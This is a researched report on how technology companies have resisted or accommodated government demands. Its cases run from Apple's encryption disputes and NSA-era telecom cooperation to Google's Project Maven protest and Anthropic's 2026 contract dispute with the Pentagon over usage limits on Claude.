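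Apple could not publish another open letter about the demand. Instead, on February 21 it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Apple said it was disappointed and that it had never built a backdoor and never would, but it did not explicitly give a reason for the change (SecurityWeek, *Apple Pulls Advanced Data Protection for New UK Users Amid Backdoor Demand*). British users lost the option of full encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, though iMessage and FaceTime stayed fully encrypted. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that Apple had in effect complied by withdrawing the feature.

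Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the claim secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and revealed that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over the power to issue such notices.

Apple's most effective ally was the US government. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review of the British demand, and in August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and that the US was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the second notice was believed to apply only to the UK. American officials had objected mainly to foreign access to Americans'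 data, so they had less reason to keep fighting once the demand no longer seemed to cover that data.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after what its judges called a change of circumstances (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), and Apple brought a second in July 2026. At a hearing that September, Apple argued that secrecy prevented any meaningful public discussion (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order*). On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. It rejected the argument that confirming this would harm national security, because newspapers had already reported the notice, citing government sources. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) stressed that the ruling was narrow, because the judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. They expect to hear that question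 in the first half of 2027.

The British government's case resembles the one Pentagon leaders made to Anthropic. A spokesperson said that judges can already authorize a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given for years. The spokesperson also said that elected governments and independent judges, not people "in the boardrooms of technology companies", should make such decisions. In late November 2026, new users in Britain still could not switch the feature on. Apple had said that existing users would have to switch it off, but had set no deadline.

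### How far the case applies to AI suppliers

Apple had an advantage in 2016 that a developer relying on contractual usage limits lacks. Apple's limit was built into the phone, so the FBI couldn't get the data until Apple acted or someone broke in. The Pentagon could have exceeded Anthropic's contractual limits without any new work by Anthropic. A developer is closer to Apple's position when a government wants it to retrain a model or remove the model's refusals. It can then argue, as Apple did, that officials who obtain one modified version will ask for others.

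The government was also compelling Apple, so it had to show a judge that some law gave it the power to do so. A government needs no such authority to stop buying from a company. The FBI had no large contract to cancel, because Apple was not selling it a phone-unlocking service and earned its income overwhelmingly from the public. Apple told the court that prosecutors had hinted they might go further and demand its source code and electronic signature if it refused to write the software. But any such demand would also have gone before a judge, and Apple could have contested it.

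Apple was also hard to replace. Prosecutors argued that no one else could produce software the phone would accept, and when the FBI found a way around Apple's security, Apple's business remained intact. But a government that dislikes an AI developer's terms can often turn to a competitor, so the developer may refuse to drop a limit, as Apple did, and still lose the government as a customer.

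## What happened to telecom and internet companies that resisted in secret?

Apple published its letter on the day a judge ordered it to help the FBI. The telephone and internet companies that the US government approached about secret surveillance from 2001 onwards could rarely object publicly, because it was illegal for them to reveal the surveillance. The public learned which of them had objected only years later, through leaks, lawsuits and declassified court files.

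### Seven companies and a secret programme

In October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some international calls and emails without a warrant. The agency also gathered records of who had called whom. It needed help from the companies that owned the networks, and two of them volunteered before Bush signed the authorization. Experts think the two were almost certainly AT&T and Verizon (Sanchez, 2013, *Five things Snowden leaks revealed about NSA’s original warrantless wiretaps*). Over five years the government spent about $102 million on the data itself, apparently in payments to the companies.

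In 2009 the NSA's inspector general drafted a classified history of the programme. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the draft in 2013. It covers the agency's dealings with seven companies, identified only by letters. Because the inspector general recorded refusals as well as agreements, the draft partly avoids the selection problem that makes private bargaining hard to study.

| Company | How it responded |
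|---|---|
| A and B | Supplied calls, emails and call records, starting between October 2001 and early 2002 |
| C | Supplied calls from October 2001, but in 2003 asked for a written order from the attorney general |
| D | Supplied a little email from April to November 2003, then helped only under the ordinary surveillance law |
| E | Its chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for the Salt Lake City Olympics, but its top lawyer later refused |
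| F | Its chief executive agreed in December 2002, but it never took part |
| G | Its top lawyer wanted outside legal advice in 2003, and the NSA dropped the request |

Fear of lawsuits explains at least two of these responses. The NSA's top lawyer said it was why Company F stayed out. Company C gave the same reason for wanting the attorney general's order, which it received within two months. Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, told the Inspectors General of several agencies that the companies' staff needed to know the attorney general had approved the programme.

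Company G got out most easily. Its lawyer asked for a second opinion from an outside lawyer, and the NSA ended the talks because it decided that the risk of disclosure outweighed whatever the company could provide. The secrecy that kept companies from complaining in public therefore also gave this one leverage. The inspector general's account of these talks mentions no penalty for the companies that stayed out, though an official who withheld a contract for that reason might not have recorded it. The programme continued without them because companies A, B and C still took part.

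### Did Qwest lose contracts for refusing?

Qwest was a telephone company based in Denver. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, and his lawyers had asked the government to seek approval from the attorney general or from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which meets in secret to authorize national security surveillance. Officials would do neither, so Qwest did not give them its customers' records, according to a passage from the article that Truthdig quoted.

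Nacchio claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest for an even earlier refusal. On February 27, 2001, more than six months before the attacks, he went to the agency's headquarters to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernize its computer systems. His lawyers said officials there also made a request he considered illegal, but the government blacked out the details before releasing the papers. That July the NSA awarded Groundbreaker to other companies, which Nacchio's lawyers called retaliation, according to CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*

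There is fairly good evidence that the NSA made a request that Qwest declined. *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration* (Gilmore, 2007) reproduced a *Denver Post* report quoting James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business and attended the meeting. Payne recalled Nacchio saying that Qwest could not do something its own lawyer had advised against, but might if someone found a legal way.

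The evidence of retaliation is weaker. Nacchio's best support is a government summary of interviews with agency lawyers. The summary said Qwest was "denied any agency work as a direct result of Mr. Nacchio's refusal", according to a defence filing quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*. The government disavowed that statement once the defence pointed it out. *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio*, also by emptywheel, notes that prosecutors produced a document listing Qwest among more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group that won Groundbreaker. Qwest therefore got some of the work, though it may have lost a larger share.

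The inspector general's draft complicates both sides' accounts if Company E was Qwest, as the same blogger presumes without confirmation (emptywheel, 2013). In that case, the NSA approached Qwest again in February 2002, and Qwest's chief executive agreed to help with the Olympics. The NSA probably would not have returned to a company it had blacklisted, and the chief executive's quick agreement suggests that the earlier objection was probably not one of principle.

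Nacchio also had a strong reason to make the claim. Prosecutors had charged him with insider trading for selling Qwest shares in 2001 when he knew the company would probably miss its revenue forecasts. He replied that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference. The trial judge would not let him argue retaliation, and in April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts and acquitted him on 23. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit $52 million.

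In *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio*, Judge McConnell (2008) wrote that the classified evidence could not have cleared Nacchio even if it was true, because an executive who knows both good and bad news that investors don't must disclose it or refrain from trading. The appeals court ordered a new trial for a different reason, the exclusion of an expert witness. Kagan, Breuer and colleagues, representing the government in *Nacchio v. United States*, told the Supreme Court that the full appeals court reinstated the conviction in February 2009.

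Lost contracts could not explain Qwest's collapse either. Nacchio said the NSA had withdrawn a $200 million contract, which Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* compared with the $3.8 billion in false revenue that regulators accused Qwest of reporting. The contract was worth less than 1 percent of the revenue Qwest had forecast for 2001.

No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated, because the answer made no difference to the insider-trading charges. Nacchio's conviction is a reason to treat his claim with caution, but doesn't disprove it. The disavowed summary makes retaliation plausible, though a complete ban on Qwest is unlikely given the subcontract.

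### How Congress protected the companies that cooperated

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping. The leak made one of the cooperating companies nervous, and it told the NSA that it no longer wanted to provide call records on the president's authority alone and would prefer a court to compel it. The FISA court signed an order in May 2006, which gave the company legal protection. Collection never paused, and the inspector general found that the order gave the NSA essentially the same power as before, though fewer people could see the records and the Justice Department had to supervise more closely.

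Another disclosure came from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, who described a "secret room" in the company's San Francisco switching centre. Wolfson's *The NSA, AT&T, and the Secrets of Room 641A* examines whether the arrangement breached federal privacy law. According to EFF, Klein's evidence showed that AT&T sent copies of internet traffic to the room, which the NSA controlled. EFF used this evidence in *Hepting v. AT&T*, a suit on behalf of AT&T's customers.

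In mid-2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss *Hepting v. AT&T*, rejecting the government's argument that the suit would expose state secrets. The government and AT&T appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) described several forms of protection that Congress had considered. The one it chose let the attorney general end a case by certifying that the government had asked for the company's help and had assured it in writing that the surveillance programme was lawful. The ACLU (2008), whose lawyers were also suing AT&T, complained that a judge would then have to dismiss the case. In June 2009 a judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar suits.

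Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency, relying on the attorney general's word, and that customers who objected should blame the government. They also feared that companies facing ruinous claims would hesitate to help in the next emergency, even when the request was lawful. One federal privacy law sets damages of at least $1,000 per person, so a suit for five million customers could have cost a company $5 billion.

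But the risk of liability had also been companies' main reason to question a doubtful request. AT&T cooperated and paid no damages. Qwest refused, and the new law did not restore any contract it might have lost. A corporate lawyer in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that a company with a written assurance would be safe even if the assurance turned out to be wrong. Immunity therefore encouraged companies to ask for written assurances and weakened their incentive to check them.

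It's hard to tell whether any company behaved differently as a result. By then the government relied less on voluntary help, because Congress had given it the power to compel companies.

### Yahoo's secret case

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let officials issue directives ordering companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo received directives that year and refused to comply, so the government asked the FISA court to compel it. Yahoo argued that searches without probable cause were unreasonable and violated the Fourth Amendment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*.

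The court ruled for the government in April 2008, and Yahoo appealed. DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reports from the unsealed papers that the government then asked the court to threaten Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The total would have passed $25 million after four weeks and $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's annual revenue, after twelve. Yahoo began to comply while its appeal continued.

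Yahoo lost the appeal on August 22, 2008. The review court held that the government needed no warrant to monitor foreign intelligence targets abroad and that its safeguards made the searches reasonable. In January 2009 the court published a censored version of its opinion that omitted Yahoo's name. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later confirmed that Yahoo was the challenger (ODNI, 2014).

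In June 2013 newspapers published leaked NSA slides that listed Yahoo as a source of data, alongside Google, Microsoft and others. Readers could not have known that Yahoo had gone to court to avoid providing data. Yahoo asked for the court files to be unsealed, and on September 11, 2014 it announced the release of more than 1,500 pages, according to The Next Web (2014). Nearly seven years after Yahoo first refused, its general counsel, Ron Bell, could tell customers that "we had to fight every step of the way".

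### Lavabit shuts down

In the summer of 2013, the FBI wanted to monitor one account at Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 customers. The account probably belonged to Snowden. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, had given investigators access to single accounts before, but he said that this time they wanted live access that would have compromised the whole system (*Guardian* report, quoted in Common Dreams, 2014). A judge ordered him to surrender the encryption keys that protected every customer.

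Levison first handed over the keys printed on eleven pages in tiny, mostly illegible type. The judge began fining him $5,000 a day on August 5. On August 7 he delivered the keys on a disk and closed the service, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*. A gag order kept him from telling his customers why he had closed it.

Levison made the keys useless for monitoring future email by closing his service, but his customers lost their accounts and he lost his business. In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty because he had not raised his arguments properly in the lower court, where he had attended one hearing without a lawyer. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* pointed out that the judges never decided the main legal question, whether the government can demand a company's master keys. Yahoo also lost, but its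 specialist lawyers got a ruling on the substance of its case.

### What the large companies won after Snowden

After the Snowden leaks, larger companies asked to publish more about the national security demands they received. On June 11, 2013, within a week of the first reports, Google asked the government to let it reveal the number of demands. It petitioned the FISA court a week later, and Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar motions. Rappler reported that the companies said the leaks were already hurting their business.

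The companies and the Justice Department settled on January 27, 2014. A letter from Deputy Attorney General James Cole (2014) let the companies either report different kinds of demand separately, in ranges of 1,000, or report how many accounts or other identifiers all the demands had targeted, in ranges of 250. Under the second format, a company with three targeted accounts would publish the same figure, "0–249", as one with 240. Companies also had to wait two years before their figures could include the first demand concerning a new product. The settlement gave the companies less than they had wanted, according to *Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure* (Holland, 2014).

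The settlement left much of the gag in place. EFF noted that it did not let a company say it had received no national security letters, which are FBI demands for records issued without a judge's approval. Twitter, which had not joined the suits, went to court in October 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers. An appeals court ruled against it in March 2023.

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request those connected to a particular person, number or similar identifier. The Act also wrote into law the ranges companies could use to report how many national security demands they received, and added narrower ranges, down to bands of 100.

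The companies' suits probably deserve much of the credit for the reporting ranges, because that was what they had asked for. But Google had already won a smaller version of this reform through private talks in March 2013, before the leaks, when it got permission to publish ranges for national security letters. The later suits extended the reform to FISA court orders.

The leaks did far more to end bulk collection than the companies' secret resistance did. By August 2013, according to the FISA court, no company that had received a bulk order for call records had challenged it. The first document published from Snowden's leaks was one of these orders, addressed to Verizon. It gave Verizon's customers, including the ACLU, the proof they needed to sue, and in May 2015 an appeals court held that the law did not authorize the programme. The law was also due to expire within weeks, so Congress had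 to act. Google, Microsoft, Apple and other technology companies lobbied for the reform, but mostly after the leaks had made the public aware of the surveillance and given the companies a commercial reason to oppose it.

### What secrecy does to a refusal

Secrecy made it hard for companies to find allies. According to the *USA Today* report, NSA officials told Qwest that it was the only large telecom company holding out. That may have been true, but Company F's lawyers had similar worries in 2002, and the two companies could not safely discuss them with each other. Even the companies that cooperated acted, in the inspector general's words, "officially unaware" of one another's agreements. Companies also could not appeal to sympathetic members of Congress without revealing the secret.

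The companies also got almost no goodwill from customers when they were deciding whether to refuse, because their resistance was secret. Qwest's refusal became public only in 2006, and Yahoo's court fight only in 2013 and 2014. The possible loss of contracts or threat of fines, however, was immediate. A company might still refuse on principle or for fear of being sued, but it could not count on customers to reward it.

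Court rulings were also more useful to the government than to the companies. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reported that officials, with the FISA court's permission, showed papers from Yahoo's case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply. Those companies could see that resistance had failed, but they had not been able to help Yahoo with its arguments or file briefs in its support. The USA FREEDOM Act reduced the government's advantage. It requires the government to publish the FISA court's significant opinions as fully as secrecy allows, and requires the court to consider appointing an outside lawyer when a case raises a new legal question.

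## What did the staff protest over Project Maven achieve?

Google's work for the Pentagon on Project Maven was also secret at first, but under a contract term rather than a gag order. After journalists exposed it in March 2018, thousands of employees could object together, which lawyers at the telephone companies had never been able to do. By June, Google's managers had decided to leave the programme. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and in 2026 the US military used software that grew out of Maven to help select targets in Iran.

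### What Google supplied

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to label vehicles, buildings and people so that analysts would know where to look.

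Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Google's engineers worked on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking certain kinds of objects, and they helped design the user interface. In October a team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would start testing the software the following June. These details come from an internal timeline and emails that The Intercept obtained for *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

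In the emails, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She added that as the programme grew, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to mean Google's revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for the programme. In that case, Google would have received $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept its 50 to 60 percent share of the first contract.

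Black also connected Maven to the Pentagon's plans to move its computing to the cloud. The Pentagon had just announced a cloud contract called JEDI, worth $10 billion over ten years, and Google was interested in it. Because of Maven, officials were speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which Black called "priceless".

Google's executives knew that the project could embarrass them. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, called it "red meat to the media". The contract with ECS barred press releases unless both companies agreed. Black warned that the news "will eventually get out" and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms, but Google made no announcement.

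### From disclosure to withdrawal

The Intercept and Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported on the contract in March 2018. Employees questioned it at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended it. Google then described the work as "non-offensive", according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. Greene told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million, well below the figure in Black's email.

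Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The Washington Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed by April 4, and *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) gives a higher total. A Google spokesman said that most of them had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project.

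The employees had anticipated the argument that competitors would do the work anyway. They wrote that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement did not make the project "any less risky for Google", because Google had a unique history and reached billions of people directly. They warned that Google would join "the ranks of companies like Palantir" (Common Dreams).

About a dozen employees resigned, and academics organised a letter supporting the staff. Asaro, who backed the letter, asked whether a global company with intimate access to billions of people's lives should strengthen one country's military dominance. The Intercept published the leaked emails on May 31. The next day Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

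Press exposure, the petition, the resignations and the leak all came within three months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The leak was probably not decisive, because a Google spokesperson had already said that week that the company was drafting principles to rule out AI in weaponry. Executives had expected bad press when they took the contract, so the scale of the staff's reaction probably surprised them more.

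### What Google gave up

On June 7, 2018, Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised to build no AI for weapons and none for surveillance that breaks international norms. It did not renounce military work, so the employees got only part of the policy they had asked for. Google also served out its Project Maven contract instead of canceling it.

Even then, Google did not leave Maven completely. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company, which Walker did not name. He also said Google was still exploring military work in fields such as cybersecurity, search and rescue, and health care. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, noted that Walker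 had not explained how Google would be paid.

Google lost no revenue from the original contract, but it gave up the growth that Black had forecast, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the JEDI competition. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. Only the first reason clearly stems from the protest, and Google might have lost to Amazon or Microsoft anyway. In December 2022 it won a share of the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies.

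Defence officials thought the episode had damaged trust. Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, said in 2018 that Google had created a moral hazard by withdrawing from the project while it ran an AI centre in China. He also argued that Maven could save soldiers' and civilians' lives. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US military officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google replied that it worked with the Pentagon, not the Chinese military.

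Apart from the comparison with China, the officials had a practical reason to worry, because commanders who rely on a system need to know that its supplier won't leave when its staff object. Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice, which limited the disruption. The Pentagon is not known to have punished Google, and the cloud award suggests that the damage to trust did not last, at least among the officials who choose suppliers.

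### Maven under Palantir

The Pentagon did not slow Maven down. It allocated another $100 million to the programme about a month after the Google contract became public. Palantir stepped in soon after Google withdrew and has remained the main industry partner.

In October 2019, seven months after Google's contract was due to end, US forces used Maven during the raid in Syria in which Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, died. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

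Work's argument that Maven could save civilians has little support so far. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a companion analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI tools had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced them, although that alone does not show that they caused the increase.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after a consultation that began in mid-2018. The protest may have given that work some urgency. But the principles were compatible with Maven, which kept growing.

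In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software platform the programme had produced. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The new limit averages about $255 million a year, very close to the figure Black had given her colleagues in 2017, though actual spending may be lower. Maven had more than 20,000 active users by May 2025, over twice as many as in January. CSIS put the later total at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

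In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was already using it.

The platform does far more than Google's software was meant to do. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. On it, a user can select a target the software has detected, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Google's description of its work as "non-offensive" may have been fair in 2018, but the kind of object labelling it worked on is now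 an early step in choosing what to strike.

### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the US military used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Shrivastav, in *Minab School Strike*, reports that at least 123 children were killed.

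The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so its account is known only from officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg. Chennamkulath (2026) summarizes what they said in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Shrivastav adds that the Pentagon had drastically cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians.

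According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Palantir's general position is that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

That position is compatible with the officials' account. The false entry was in the military's own records, and a system can work as designed while passing on an error faster than anyone checks it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up such mistakes. CSIS had judged that the platform could speed up targeting without losing rigour, but if the officials' account is right, it did not do so at Minab.

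### Google's return to military work

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, six years and eight months after publishing it. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Almost 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had eventually signed. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

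In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees gave several reasons for the different result. Layoffs across the industry had made staff easier to replace. One person who had resigned over Maven said Google had learned from the protest and made it harder for employees to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many employees did not know about the new deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered for refusing.

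Google made its 2018 pledge publicly, in line with Schelling's theory, but no law or contract enforced it. The pledge bound Google only while someone could punish the company for breaking it. Google's staff had been the most important audience for the pledge, and by 2025 they had much less power to punish the company for going back on it.

### A lasting norm or a change of supplier?

On a favourable reading, the protest established a norm that held for nearly seven years. Google did not renew its Maven contract, cited its own principles as a reason for not bidding on JEDI, and became warier of defence work. But the norm was narrow and mostly limited to Google. Amazon and Microsoft kept competing for military contracts. In 2021 Google joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, despite objections from some of its employees and shareholders.

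Critics can argue that the protest only moved the work to Palantir, a firm with fewer reservations about military work. Maven's later history fits this argument, but the argument may overstate the protest's effect. Palantir specialised in combining data from many sources, while Google had worked mainly on recognising objects in images. Even if Google had stayed, the Pentagon might have hired Palantir to build the larger platform and used Google's software as one component.

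The protesters had also made no demands of the Pentagon. They wanted Google to stay out of "the business of war", which it could do even if another company took over the work. But having a replacement supplier ended any hope of keeping AI out of targeting. Black had described the contest for Maven as a "race among AI heavyweights", so the Pentagon knew which other companies wanted the work. It had alternatives again in 2026. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that the government, while removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems, disclosed in a legal brief that it was using Elon Musk's Grok model in Project Maven against Iran.

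Google's departure may also have made Maven less likely to include features that prevent civilian harm. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Google's worried engineers might have proposed some without being asked, but after March 2019 they no longer could. Their managers might have ignored their proposals, or the Pentagon might have declined whatever they built.

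## How did Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon become a public dispute?

Unlike Google's protesters, who wanted their company out of military work, Anthropic wanted to continue its own. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security risk at the time.

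Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates the Pentagon's first demand for "all lawful uses" to September 2025, when the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil. Less than six months later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude.

### Why the Pentagon wanted new terms

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, negotiated for the Pentagon as under secretary for research and engineering. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) includes a transcript of an August 2026 podcast on which he gave his account. Michael said he took charge of AI six months into the job, read the existing contracts and found "25 pages of restrictions". As he remembered them, they ruled out using AI to manage a battle or to defend against a missile attack. He argued that Boeing doesn't tell the military where it can fly a plane it has bought, and that an AI company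 shouldn't tell the military how to use its AI either, as long as the military obeys the law.

CDR Salamander, who writes about defence, faced a similar problem while serving with the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Some countries sent troops but did not let them fight. In his example, a district might have 2,500 allied troops, but a commander could send only 100 of them into combat. A military that buys software from many companies, each with its own conditions, could have the same problem.

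Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. He described how defence leaders discovered how indispensable Anthropic had become and realized they might lose access to it (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). On the podcast, he said the Pentagon needed time to bring in other vendors.

His account doesn't fit the looser terms in force by January 2026, so he may have been describing older ones.

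### The missile question

The two sides' best-known argument took place in early December 2025, when Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a ‘God Complex’* quotes a defence official's account of Anthropic's answer: "You could call us and we'd work it out." An officer with two minutes to shoot down a missile has no time to make that call. Anthropic called the official's account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. On the podcast, Michael said that about 20 people had heard the exchange, including furious former soldiers.

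Michael gave a narrower account in a March 2026 court declaration. He said that at a contract meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Both sides may have been describing the same conversation, with Anthropic offering exceptions as flexibility and Michael hearing a supplier ask for an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic says it never asked for such a role, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it sought any control beyond its usage limits.

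In Michael's podcast example, a person with a joystick fires at the missile, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't obviously apply. But officers can't stop to interpret a contract during an attack, so the Pentagon had good reason to want the boundary settled beforehand. It could have settled it by writing missile defence into the contract as a permitted use while keeping the ban.

The Pentagon's broader fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. It added that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly. Government lawyers later focused on whether Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, which is harder to disprove. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier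 than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### What Amodei and Michael wrote to each other

The public first saw the emails between Amodei and Michael in a court filing on June 30, 2026. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December helped delay the talks by weeks. By the time Michael wrote again on January 14, Hegseth had issued his any-lawful-use order, which made an exception for Anthropic harder to grant.

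Amodei replied on January 15 and explained his proposed limits in detail. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the proposed limits "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles".

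On weapons, Amodei worried that a mistake by Claude could kill civilians or American troops. In a February 28 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said he had no objection to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous ones. Michael wrote that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. His point has some force, since software that identifies an incoming drone may also be able to identify a target on the ground.

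The two men disagreed more about surveillance, because Amodei objected to practices that were already legal. In an essay that January, he had imagined a powerful AI reading billions of conversations to find disloyal groups. In the interview, he gave the more ordinary example of the government buying data collected by private firms and using AI to analyse it in bulk. He said this was lawful but had not been useful before AI. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore have allowed the surveillance he wanted to prevent.

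Michael wanted the Pentagon to remain free to make its own national security decisions. In one email, he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Under that principle, Congress could restrict the purchase of data if it thought the practice was dangerous, and the Pentagon would have to comply whichever model it used.

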